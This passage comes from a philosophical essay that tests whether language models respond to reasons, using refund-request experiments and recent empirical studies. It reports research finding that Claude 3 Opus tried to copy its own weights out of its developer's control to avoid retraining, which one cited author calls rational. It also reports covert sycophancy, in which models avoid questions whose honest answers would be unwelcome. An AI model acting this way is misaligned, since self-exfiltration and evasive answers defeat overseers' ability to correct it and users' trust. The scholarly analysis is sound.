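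Language models give further reason to doubt that an agent that can react to one reason can react to any other. Without a random-number tool, Foster's models often worked out that they should mix their moves, then repeated the same move anyway. They react to plenty of other reasons, but they seem to have recognised this one without being able to act on it. A test of whether a model reacts to a particular reason should therefore use that reason, since the model's reaction to a different one may not carry over.

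Todd and Tognazzini argue that receptivity can have local gaps. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise yours. His pattern of recognition is regular apart from this one gap, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfection, so on their account he is responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini find that unfair, because he couldn't have seen the reason against it. If we say instead that the gap makes his whole pattern unintelligible, he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

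They consider three repairs. The first is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, but this rules out blind spots that people might really have. The second is more modest and says that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. But Tony could then be blind to the whole type that includes pain, while recognising reasons of every other type. The third is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. The refund case needs something like this third requirement. A model might make allowances for broken legs and heart attacks but not for a stay in a psychiatric ward, so an impressive record with the first two would be little evidence of how it treated a customer who had been in a psychiatric ward.

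### Five changes to the refund request

We can apply the account to the invented refund case through experiments. In each one, we change one thing in the prompt, keep the model and its settings the same, and count the refunds in 100 runs. We should expect the last three figures in the table if the model responds to the hospital stay as a reason for leniency.

| Test | Change to the prompt | Refunds in 100 runs |
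|---|---|---|
| None | Original message | 70 |
| Removal | Delete the hospital stay | 20 |
| Control | Replace an irrelevant detail with another of equal length | 68 |
| Rewording | State the hospital stay in different words | About 70 expected |
| Defeater | Add a policy that excludes medical grounds | A fall towards 20 expected |
| Substitution | Give a different reason of the same kind | A similar rise above 20 expected |

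The removal test measures counterfactual sensitivity, the degree to which a choice would change if one consideration changed and everything else stayed the same. Removing the illness lowers the refund rate by 50 percentage points, from 70 late refunds in 100 to 20. This rules out one possible explanation of the original result, that the model would grant refunds just as often to a polite customer who had simply forgotten the date. The remaining 20 refunds show that the illness is not the only thing that leads the model to grant one.

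However, deleting the hospital stay also shortens the message and removes a personal detail, and either change might have caused the fall. The control test begins to check for this. Suppose the customer's message also includes a sentence, about as long as the one about the hospital, saying that the parcel came in a blue box. The experimenter replaces this with a sentence about a green bag and leaves the hospital stay in place. The rate is then 68, and the difference from 70 is small enough to be chance, so not every edit of that size lowers the rate. In a stricter version, the experimenter replaces the sentence about the hospital with the one about the blue box. The rate should then be near 20 if the model is responding to the illness. If it were 68 instead, almost any sentence would have earned the customer a refund, and the fall in the removal test would have had nothing to do with illness.

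Rewording separates the fact from the words that express it. "I was in hospital until the ninth" could become "The surgeon didn't let me go home until the ninth". A rate of about 70 would rule out dependence on the word "hospital". A large fall would be a framing effect, a change in choice caused by wording, order or layout that has no bearing on the reasons. Few rewordings are exact equivalents, so it helps to try several. The surgeon version, for example, implies an operation, which might be a slightly better excuse. The experimenter can also use the word "hospital" without giving an excuse, by having the customer mention that they live opposite the hospital. This version should do no better than the message with no excuse.

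A defeater is a fact that cancels the force of a reason without removing it. Suppose the shop adds a policy that late refunds are never available on medical grounds. The message is unchanged, but the hospital stay it describes no longer favours a refund, so the rate should fall towards 20. If the rate remained at 70, medical talk would be raising it even when irrelevant. This test is the closest to Fischer and Ravizza's, which introduces a reason to do otherwise instead of removing the reason for the act.

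A policy is an instruction, so the model might obey it without weighing anything. A rate of zero might mean that the model had read the policy as a ban on all late refunds. Using a plain fact instead avoids this problem. For example, if the customer left hospital three weeks before the deadline, the stay is a poor excuse, but nobody has told the model what to conclude from the dates.

For the substitution test, the experimenter takes the message with no excuse, which led to 20 refunds, and adds a death in the family. If refunds rose about as much as they did with the hospital stay, that would rule out a narrow rule about medical matters and suggest that the model responds to something more general, such as hardship the customer could not help. If refunds did not rise, the hospital stay might still have been the reason for the original refunds. Some clerks make allowances only for illness,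 and illness is still their reason when they do.

The experimenter can also vary the strength of the reason. A model should grant at least as many refunds for a stay of three weeks as for a stay of three nights. If it granted fewer, it would resemble the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

### Two reasons that would each have been enough

Suppose the customer was in hospital and has also shopped at the store for twenty years. Both facts favour leniency. Here are invented results for all four combinations.

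| | Long custom mentioned | Long custom not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital stay mentioned** | 75 | 70 |
| **Hospital stay not mentioned** | 65 | 20 |

If an experimenter removes only the hospital stay from the full message, refunds fall from 75 to 65. If the experimenter removes only the long custom, they fall from 75 to 70. Removing both brings refunds down to 20, because either fact alone is enough to keep them high. An experimenter who removed only one fact at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters much and that the model is simply generous.

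Philosophers call such a choice overdetermined. Added to a bare request, the hospital stay raises the number of refunds by 50 and the long custom raises it by 45, but together they raise it by only 55. One way to divide the credit is to average what each fact adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The hospital stay adds 50 or 10, which averages 30, and the long custom adds 45 or 5, which averages 25. These averages sum to the joint effect of 55. It is better to report all four figures than only the averages, because the averages would be the same if the hospital stay always added 30 and the long custom always added 25, with neither making the other redundant.

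Testing every combination of reasons soon takes too many runs. Two reasons require four versions of the message, and five require 32, or 3,200 runs at 100 runs per version. An experimenter who can't run them all should at least test each reason alone and test the full message with each reason removed in turn.

We cannot tell from the four choice rates in the full table what happened within a run, because different processes could produce the same rates. The model may have noticed the illness, settled on a refund and never considered the customer's long history, which would then have played no part in the choice, like Black. In other runs, both facts may have counted at once. Fischer restricts his 1997 account to cases of the first kind, in which one cause operates and another is available as a backup, and leaves simultaneous causes for a fuller theory.

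### Thermostats, trigger words and warm prose

A thermostat passes a simple counterfactual test. It turned the heating on because the room was cold, and it would not have done so if the room had been warm. Nobody concludes that the thermostat acts for reasons, so passing such tests may seem to show very little.

But an ordinary thermostat fails most of the others. It keeps heating the house when everyone is away on holiday and there is no reason to heat it. It doesn't adjust for a visitor with a fever who needs a warmer room. A hot lamp beside the sensor will make it switch off the heating while the room is still cold. Moderate responsiveness requires recognizing many different reasons, including moral ones, and a device that measures only one quantity cannot do that.

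This reply has a limit, because engineers can improve the thermostat by adding a sensor that detects whether anyone is at home, then a feed of energy prices, then a setting for people who are ill. Each addition lets the device pass another test, but none marks the point at which it begins to respond to reasons. Likewise, a programmer could write a short refund rule that looks for medical grounds and checks whether the policy excludes them. The best way to expose such a rule is to substitute excuses that the programmer would not have thought of. A customer might say she missed the deadline because she was giving evidence at a murder trial, or because a landslide had closed the only road out of her village. Language models have learned from so much text that it is hard to be sure any excuse is new to them, but testing many unusual ones would still give far better evidence than testing a single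 hospital stay.

Someone may reply that responding to a reason requires grasping it *as* a reason, and that no pattern of behaviour amounts to that. On this view, the five tests can provide evidence that a model isn't responding to a reason, but they can never establish that it is.

Another objection is that the model may react to cues in the text instead of the reason they express. Rewording the text can rule out a reaction to single words, but not to a loose cluster of medical and apologetic phrases. Psychologists have raised a similar doubt about people, who often decide by rules of thumb. The philosopher Emma Borg discusses that doubt in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025). She thinks that people who act from habit without considering any reasons are not responding to reasons, but that people who use a rule of thumb may be, because they still consider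 evidence, only less of it. For example, a busy clerk who skims messages for signs of medical trouble may well be responding to the customers' illnesses through those cues.

We need to know whether the cue stops influencing the model's choice when it no longer indicates the reason. If the message says the customer left hospital three weeks before the deadline, it contains as many medical phrases as before, but a careful reader would no longer excuse the delay. A model that still granted the refund would be responding to the medical phrases.

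Deviant causal chains are harder to exclude. For example, the illness might lead the model to write warmly, and the warm prose might then lead it to grant a refund. This route passes the removal test, since without the illness there is no warmth. It also passes the control test and, because a bereavement calls for sympathy too, the substitution test. The defeater might expose it, because the model could go on sounding sorry for a customer whose excuse had failed. But a strict policy might also make the prose less warm, and then the refund rate would fall just as it would if the model had weighed the policy. A more direct test would be to change the suspected link itself, by instructing the model to write curtly to everyone, and see whether the illness still made a difference. If it did, the warmth was not essential, although some other deviant route might be.

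Fischer's theory does not supply a general solution. His account of responsibility for consequences assumes that in the alternative scenario the agent acts "for the relevant reason qua reason", meaning that the agent responds to it as a reason and not to some side effect of it. We can't assume this about the model, because it is what we want to establish. The tests can rule out particular rival explanations one at a time, but we would still need an account of what it is to be moved by a reason as a reason.

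### What counts as the mechanism

All these tests require the mechanism to stay the same, so their results depend on what we take the mechanism to be. Fischer admits he has no explicit criterion for telling one mechanism from another. He relies on clear cases and suggests that where we are unsure about the mechanism, we will also be unsure about responsibility.

Experimenters can hold a language model fixed more exactly than they can a person, by using the same network, temperature and system prompt in every run. But this doesn't settle which parts belong to the mechanism. Suppose that in one of the 30 refusals the model's chain of thought begins, "The deadline is a firm rule." If the mechanism is the network together with that sentence, changing the illness may have almost no effect, because the sentence already makes a refusal very likely. If the mechanism is the network alone, which writes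 a new chain of thought each time, the illness makes a difference of 50 refunds in 100. A description that included the random seed and the exact prompt would be so narrow that it allowed only one outcome. One as broad as "whatever the shop uses for refunds" would count the model as responsive if the shop could replace it with a better one.

Sometimes a change of reason also changes the mechanism. Suppose the shop's software sends any message that mentions illness to a more lenient model. Deleting the hospital stay would then cause a different network to answer, and the fall from 70 to 20 would reflect the difference between the two networks rather than how either one responds to illness. The combined system might still count as responsive to illness, but because of the routing software rather than the lenient model.

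Experimenters can avoid the worst of this by stating before the test which parts they will hold fixed, and by choosing a description that fits their claim. Testing a claim about the network requires varying everything around it, while testing a claim about the shop's deployed model requires using the shop's own system prompt, tools and settings.

### Is weak responsiveness enough?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that developers should treat AI systems as agents to cooperate with instead of tools to control. She lists five dimensions of agency: self-preservation, the ability to initiate action, psychological continuity, weak reasons-responsiveness and a stable personality. She writes that weak reasons-responsiveness "is sufficient" for both humans and machines, and that current language models "arguably" display some already.

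She cites Fischer and Ravizza's book for the weak version, but they used it only as a "first approximation" and replaced it with the moderate version because of the strange patterns it allows. This does not refute her, since they were asking what makes someone morally responsible and she is asking what makes something an agent. A young child may be an agent without being responsible for much. Her claim is also more modest than it may sound, because weak responsiveness is only one of her five dimensions.

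For a language model, though, the weak standard is almost too easy to meet. It requires only one scenario in which the model has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so every possible answer will turn up in some run unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Even a model that ignored the content of every message would sometimes refuse a refund that it had good reason to refuse. This fails to meet the standard only because the model didn't refuse for that reason. Fischer makes the corresponding point about people, that the mere possibility of a different outcome through an accident or a random process does not give an agent the ability to do otherwise. For systems that sample their answers, a useful version of the weak standard would therefore have to require that the reason shift the choice rate, which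 again calls for the removal test and its controls.

Sekatskaya's main evidence is that models reconcile competing demands. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone asked to review a friend's mediocre novel. She argues that no fixed algorithm could handle such cases unless it tracked what people want. This is plausible, but a model could also write a tactful review out of habit. To test which explanation is right, someone could tell the model that the friend is about to submit the book to a publisher and wants to hear every fault, then check whether the review becomes harsher.

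She also cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which comes closer to what the claim needs. She reports that, in one setting, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own network out of the company's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.5 per cent of the time when it had no information about a new training objective. This has the form of a removal test, and the difference is large. Sekatskaya considers the behaviour rational from the model's own point of view, since retraining would have altered its values. A defeater would help to distinguish a response to that threat from a response to alarming text about retraining. The experimenters could leave the text in place and add that the company had since abandoned the plan.

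## How much of models' variation follows the considerations at stake?

When an experimenter deletes the hospital stay from the refund request, the refund rate falls from 70 per cent to 20 per cent. But 30 of the 100 answers to the original message are refusals, and 20 of the 100 answers to the message without the hospital stay are refunds. Rewording the message may change some answers too. Statisticians separate such influences by calculating the variance, a measure of how much outcomes differ from one another, and dividing it among its sources. For a language model, these include the reasons in the prompt, the wording of the prompt and the random draws. The share due to the reasons depends partly on the experimenter's design and on the temperature, so it is not a straightforward score for how far the model acts for reasons.

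### Dividing the variance

Suppose the experimenter writes a chatty and a formal version of the refund request, and sends each with and without mentioning the hospital stay. The choice rates below are invented.

| | Chatty wording | Formal wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital stay mentioned** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Hospital stay not mentioned** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

We count a refund as 1 and a refusal as 0. If refunds occur at a rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer never changes and highest when refunds and refusals are equally common. If the experimenter sends all four messages equally often, the overall rate is 0.45 and the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides this into three parts:

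Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *R*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] | *R*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *W*)]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *R* is whether the message mentions the hospital stay, *W* is the wording, and E stands for an average. The terms on the right are the variation from the reason, the wording and the sampling, in that order.

To find the reason's part, we compare the average rates with and without the hospital stay. These are 0.7 and 0.2, each 0.25 from the overall rate of 0.45, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. For the wording, we hold the reason fixed and see how far the rate moves. In both rows of the table, each wording's rate is 0.1 from the row's average, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.0100. Sampling accounts for the variation that remains when the experimenter resends the same message. The values of *p*(1 − *p*) for the four messages are 0.16, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.1750.

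The three parts add up to the total variance of 0.2475. The reason accounts for 25 per cent of it, the wording for 4 per cent and sampling for 71 per cent. Sampling accounts for most of the variance even though the hospital stay makes a refund three and a half times as likely.

These shares also depend on which messages the experimenter chooses. If only one message in ten mentioned the hospital stay, the reason's share would fall from 25 to 12 per cent, even though the model would treat every message as before.

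The wording may also affect how much effect the reason has. Suppose that with the hospital stay the refund rates were 0.9 for the chatty message and 0.5 for the formal one, and that without it both were 0.2. The averages would still be 0.7 and 0.2, so the reason's part would not change. But the hospital stay would add 70 refunds per 100 requests when the message was chatty and only 30 when it was formal. The formula assigns this difference to the wording, whose part doubles to 0.0200. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction, and it is better to report it separately.

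### Turning the temperature up and down

The temperature affects the shares even more. Suppose the model decides with a single token, "Yes" or "No". The softmax formula then gives a simple rule for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes":

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*z*_Yes − *z*_No) / *T*

The scores *z* come from the network, and the operator sets the temperature *T*. At a temperature of 1, a rate of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85 and a rate of 0.2 to log-odds of −1.39, so the hospital stay shifts the log-odds by 2.23. This shift is inversely proportional to the temperature, so multiplying the observed shift by the temperature always gives 2.23, the shift in the network's own scores.

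| Temperature | Rate with hospital stay | Rate without | Reason's share of variance | Unscaled shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 62% | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 25% | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 7% | 2.23 |

An operator could thus raise the reason's share from 7 to 62 per cent by lowering the temperature, without changing what the network computes about illness. A large sampling share therefore does not show that reasons are absent, since it may only reflect a high temperature setting.

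A consistent answer doesn't show that a model is acting for a reason. If a model grants every refund request, its decisions don't vary, so there is no variation to attribute to the considerations or to anything else, and the model may be ignoring what the requests say. Gemma 4 was consistent in this way in Foster's game, where it always chose whichever option came first.

Low temperatures can also hide a reason's effect. Suppose the refund rates at a temperature of 1 were 0.9 with the hospital stay and 0.6 without it. Both are above one half, so as the temperature approached zero, the model would grant the refund every time in both cases. An experimenter who tested only near zero would find no effect, even though the hospital stay still shifted the network's scores by 1.79.

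The rule is exact only for decisions that take one token. When a model reasons in writing first, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and no simple correction can undo the accumulated effects. Experimenters can still report the uncorrected choice rates along with the temperature, and repeat the test at more than one temperature.

### What the measured shares contain

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) divided up the variance in real models' answers. They asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 answers to each version from each model. They used an automated system to score the ideas for originality, and counted the ideas in each answer.

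| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | about 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Repeated runs account for only 11 per cent of the variance in originality, far less than the 71 per cent in the refund example. One likely reason is that each answer's originality score is an average over all its ideas, typically nearly 50, which reduces random variation, whereas the outcome in the refund example is a single yes or no.

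The 36 per cent of variation attributed to the prompt is harder to interpret, because it doesn't separate the effect of what someone asks for from the effect of how they word or type it. Five of the ten prompts added a strategy, such as a warning against generic ideas or an instruction to adopt a highly creative persona. A request for unusual ideas is a reason to produce them, so responding to it is not a framing effect. Four other prompts made minor changes to the basic request, such as paraphrasing it or adding random misspellings.

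In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed standard test questions only in ways that should not matter. They added typos, extra spaces or stray quotation marks to questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, or paraphrased them, always keeping the correct answer the same. They scored each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, which allows the same kind of calculation as in the refund case. In most of the models whose weights are public, these changes accounted for about half of the variance in scores, and differences in question difficulty accounted for the rest. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the changes accounted for more than a quarter.

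However, Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they could not separate the effect of the changes from that of sampling. In the refund example, their method would combine the wording's 4 per cent and sampling's 71 per cent into a single figure. They therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. Sampling can't explain much of Claude's share, because they ran Claude at a temperature of zero. Written reasoning helped Claude only a little, reducing the accuracy it lost to the most harmful changes from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

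On questions about values, which have no agreed answer, the wording can matter as much as anything else. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They measured how much each model's answers varied over ten random seeds and over 30 wordings of the system prompt, added the two amounts, and divided the sum by how much the models differed from one another. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, which means the variation within a model was larger than the differences that researchers use to describe one model as more traditional or more secular than another.

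Nguyen and Ahmad chose a strict formula that adds the standard deviations for seeds and wordings. The usual formula for independent sources adds their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and takes the square root. If seeds and wordings each had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models had one of 1, the strict formula would give 1.2 and the usual one 0.85. Some of the 49 pairs might therefore pass under the usual formula. But Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't vary the seed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded its sampling noise as zero, so its figures are too low.

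A more basic limitation for our question is that these ratios divide by the differences between models. If all 12 models gave the same answer for the same good reason, the divisor would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous. The study's results on framing are clearer. When the system prompt changed from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one, Mistral-7B's position on a map of the world's cultures shifted by as much as 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, while Qwen2.5-3B's shifted by at most 0.11.

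### Changing the moral considerations

To find out how much of the variation follows reasons, experimenters have to change the reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) does this with 302 moral dilemmas in which someone can do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Each dilemma has up to three variations. One spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Another describes the victims' suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning their screams. A third turns strangers into people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages become "your family".

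The researchers tested 22 models at a temperature of 1, with 60 runs for each version of a dilemma. They averaged the results over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the two options. This keeps the form of the question from distorting the comparison but hides how much the form mattered. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

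The experiment resembles the removal test in reverse, since it adds a consideration instead of deleting one. However, it lacks the control test. Sauter and Schirmer compared each variation with the original dilemma, but not with a version that added an equally long irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the gang's van.

The shift towards breaking the rule was about the same size however firmly a model kept the rule in the original dilemmas. This is evidence against the explanation that extra text of any kind makes the answers more haphazard. Most models rarely broke the rule to begin with, so more haphazard answers would be closer to an even split, which would look like a greater willingness to break it. The models that kept the rule most firmly would then have shifted the most, because they started furthest from an even split. The similar shifts don't count against the possibility that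 almost any added detail about a crisis nudges models towards action.

It is also doubtful that all three variations add a reason. The researchers deliberately kept the outcomes the same and changed only what stood out. Anyone who knows that killing the leader will save the hostages already knows that it will prevent further deaths, so stating this may be closer to framing than to a new consideration. The same applies to the screams, unless they indicate worse suffering than in the original. Changing strangers to family does alter the facts, and many people think family ties give a person additional reasons. Most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit, but in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version caused the largest shift, at 12 points, and the explicit benefit the smallest, at 8.

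The experiment would be more informative if it included a variation that counts in favour of keeping the rule. For example, the gang's leader could be the decider's brother. A model that responded to family ties should then become less willing to kill him, while a model that leaned towards action whenever the story became more dramatic would become more willing.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

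The models in the moral dilemmas only had to say what they would do. Economists often put more trust in revealed preferences, which people show through choices that affect them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, adapted this idea to 20 models from ten providers. They offered each model two tasks at a time and required it to do the one it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a short list of items and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing metaphors. Most models chose the short list more often when the task was tedious, even when the creative task required the same amount of text. Simply avoiding work would not explain this difference, because it would lead a model to choose the short list for every task. The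 gap between the two kinds of task was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap had a correlation of 0.83 with a general index of capability. Among the nine that did not reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance in so small a group.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models label Quora-style questions for various features, including whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. When choosing which question to answer, the models strongly avoided those that rated high on this feature. The aversion measured 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing such a question when its other labelled features were equal. The researchers call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the unwelcome truth by answering something else.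 They acknowledge that an unlabelled feature that tends to accompany unwelcome truths could be responsible.

The order of the options also mattered, sometimes more than their content. Given two professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the one listed first by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Models that reasoned before answering had much weaker position biases on average, perhaps because they considered both options more fully.

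Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the position bias separately, so it does not distort the preferences they report. The bias can still decide an individual choice. On the Quora questions, Llama 3.3 70B's bias towards the first option was 483 points. A model with that bias and a 310-point aversion to unwelcome truths would favour an unwelcome question by 173 points if it came first. It would choose that question about 73 per cent of the time, and anyone who saw only that choice would infer the opposite of the model's preference.

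### Whether the preferences fit together

If a model weighs the same considerations in the same way each time, its choices should be consistent. The simplest failure is a cycle, in which it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 on the Quora questions, or −0.60 after excluding models with strong position biases. On the professional tasks, the same exclusion weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 13. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weaker framing effects. The researchers reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair point about coherence, but a model that merely stops favouring the first option has not necessarily become better at weighing the options' merits.

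A stricter test is whether a model's numbers agree as well as its rankings. Suppose a model reads a traveller's description of what they want and estimates that they would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $460 for flight B, which costs $330. A is worth $100 more than its price and B is worth $130 more, so B is the better buy by $30. If someone asks the model directly how far B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive, the answer should be an increase of $30. An answer that B would have to be $10 cheaper would imply that A is the better buy, which contradicts the model's estimates.

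Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this kind of test on six models with flights, apartments and hotels. They asked every question 15 times and compared the averages, because sampling alone could make individual answers disagree. For each model, they then looked for a set of dollar values for the items that would reproduce its average answers. No model had a set that fitted all its answers. The best set typically missed by 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

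Two ways of asking about the same flight and traveller gave reliably different results in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 per cent. Because the facts were the same in both questions, these disagreements are framing effects, and further sampling would not remove them. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the study shows little about any of their own. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether models are less consistent than people.

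Inconsistent choices may also come from mistakes in carrying out a consistent preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. A simplified version of their rule gives the probability of choosing option *a* out of *n* options:

*P*(*a*) = (1 − *ε*) · exp(*βu*ₐ) / Σ_b exp(*βu*_b) + *ε* / *n*

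Here *u*ₐ is how good the option is according to the agent's preferences. The precision *β* measures how reliably the agent chooses the better option, and *ε* is the chance that it lapses and chooses at random. The rule has the form of softmax, with *β* in place of 1/*T*, but *β* describes errors in the whole decision, not just the sampler's setting. The full model also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the previous move.

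Abels and colleagues studied Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. The models first took 15 tests, mostly adapted from behavioural economics, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. All three gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. They then played three games in which they could contribute to a common fund, pay to avert a shared loss or draw on a shared resource. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test results predicted, so poor planning alone does not explain the difference.

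The models' behaviour was more consistent between games. Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with particular priorities, fitted the rule to a persona's choices in one game, and used it to predict that persona's choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended priorities and assumed perfect play. Something about how the models make decisions therefore carries over from game to game, even though little carries over from the tests.

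The tendencies that carry over may be partly preference and partly habit. A small contribution to the common fund could reflect indifference to the partner or a failure to look ahead, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. They also described each game in only one way, so they could not tell how much the results depended on the wording.

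### Free time and the option to stop

In most of these experiments, researchers ask a model to choose between two options. Free time might seem a better place to look for volitional choices, since nobody tells the model what to do with it. Wang and colleagues asked 20 models for 20 pieces of writing each, on any subject and in any style. A model classified the 400 pieces and labelled 84 per cent of them "contemplative". The most common themes were memory and attention.

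The models' choices differed more when they had a computer terminal and the web. The researchers told the models they had some free time and could do whatever they liked. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as images of the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models took more actions and explored more topics.

Wang and colleagues then used the free writing to test whether models would choose similar work over other tasks. They had a model invent questions that the essays could have answered, such as one about what makes fungi so special, and had models choose between these and real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure" and argue that training does not obviously explain it, because developers reward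 models for helping users, not for musing.

This result shows that the models' behaviour in the two settings is related. It would be unsurprising, though, if a model tended to choose a question whose answer it was already likely to write. People also have default topics, and someone who always talks about their garden may do so because gardens interest them or because the topic comes to mind first. An experimenter could tell the model that a user is waiting for help with a broken computer and see whether it still writes about memory. If it helped the user instead, that would be evidence that it responds to the user's need, but not that it had a reason for choosing memory before.

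The models in the free-time experiment could also end the session at any time. Some of the weaker ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often became confused by the tools and quit early, so stopping is poor evidence on its own that a model objected to continuing.

The same caution applies to a chatbot that can leave a conversation. Suppose the shop lets its customer-service model end chats, with no instructions about when to do so, and the model often leaves when customers insult it. To test whether the insults are its reason for leaving, the experimenter could send the same complaint without them. In a second version, a polite customer could repeat the insults a courier shouted at them, so that the offensive words remain but aren't directed at the model. In a third, the customer could insult the model and then apologise. A model that left whenever rude words appeared would probably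 leave every chat except the first.

### Why a stable preference is not yet a reason

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. By that definition, Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to choose the first task on the list would be one of the most stable preferences in their study. But being first on the list is not a reason to choose a task, so a disposition can be stable without being a response to a reason.

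Knowing a preference also doesn't tell us the chooser's reason for it. We might know that Larry prefers Gus's barbershop to all others without knowing whether he goes there for the haircut or the cream soda. Similarly, a model might choose the shorter list of temperatures because training has made it less likely to continue repetitive text. That would be a cause of its choice but not a consideration it acts on. Or it might choose the shorter list because it takes account of the greater risk of error in a long one, which would be a sensible reason.

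To distinguish these, the experimenter would have to change what is at stake. If the model avoids the long list because of the risk of error, it should do so less often when the prompt says that a calculator will check every line. If the prompt says that a hospital needs all 160 conversions for its records, a model that responds to reasons should choose the long list more often. Wang and colleagues varied the length and kind of task, but not the importance of finishing it.

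The unwelcome questions allow a test like the earlier one with the friend's novel. If the person asking wants to hear every fault, an honest answer may be just as harsh but is no longer unwelcome. A model that still avoided the question would be avoiding criticism rather than the risk of disappointing someone.

A strong preference could even make a model less responsive. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a preference by how far the choice rate is from 50 per cent, and find that more capable models have stronger preferences. A model that chose the short list 99 per cent of the time, regardless of what anyone needed, would score highly on that measure. The customer-service model favours a refund less strongly, at 70 per cent, but most of that preference is due to the hospital stay. Sauter and Schirmer's results also suggest that the strength of a preference and responsiveness are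 separate.

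## Do the reasons models state explain what they chose?

We can ask a language model why it made a choice, just as we could ask Larry why he goes to Gus's barbershop, and asking takes much less computation than running hundreds of altered prompts. When the customer-service model cites the hospital stay, its explanation is faithful if the stay influenced the choice and otherwise unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. The removal test supported the explanation in that invented example. When researchers compare real models' stated reasons with what changes their choices, they find that the two agree more often than guessing would produce, but not often enough to accept a stated reason without checking it.

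### How well people explain their own choices

People also explain their own choices less accurately than they tend to think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked why, they praised the quality of the pair they had chosen. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that position could have mattered.

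In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the rate of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students rarely mentioned the memorised words. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

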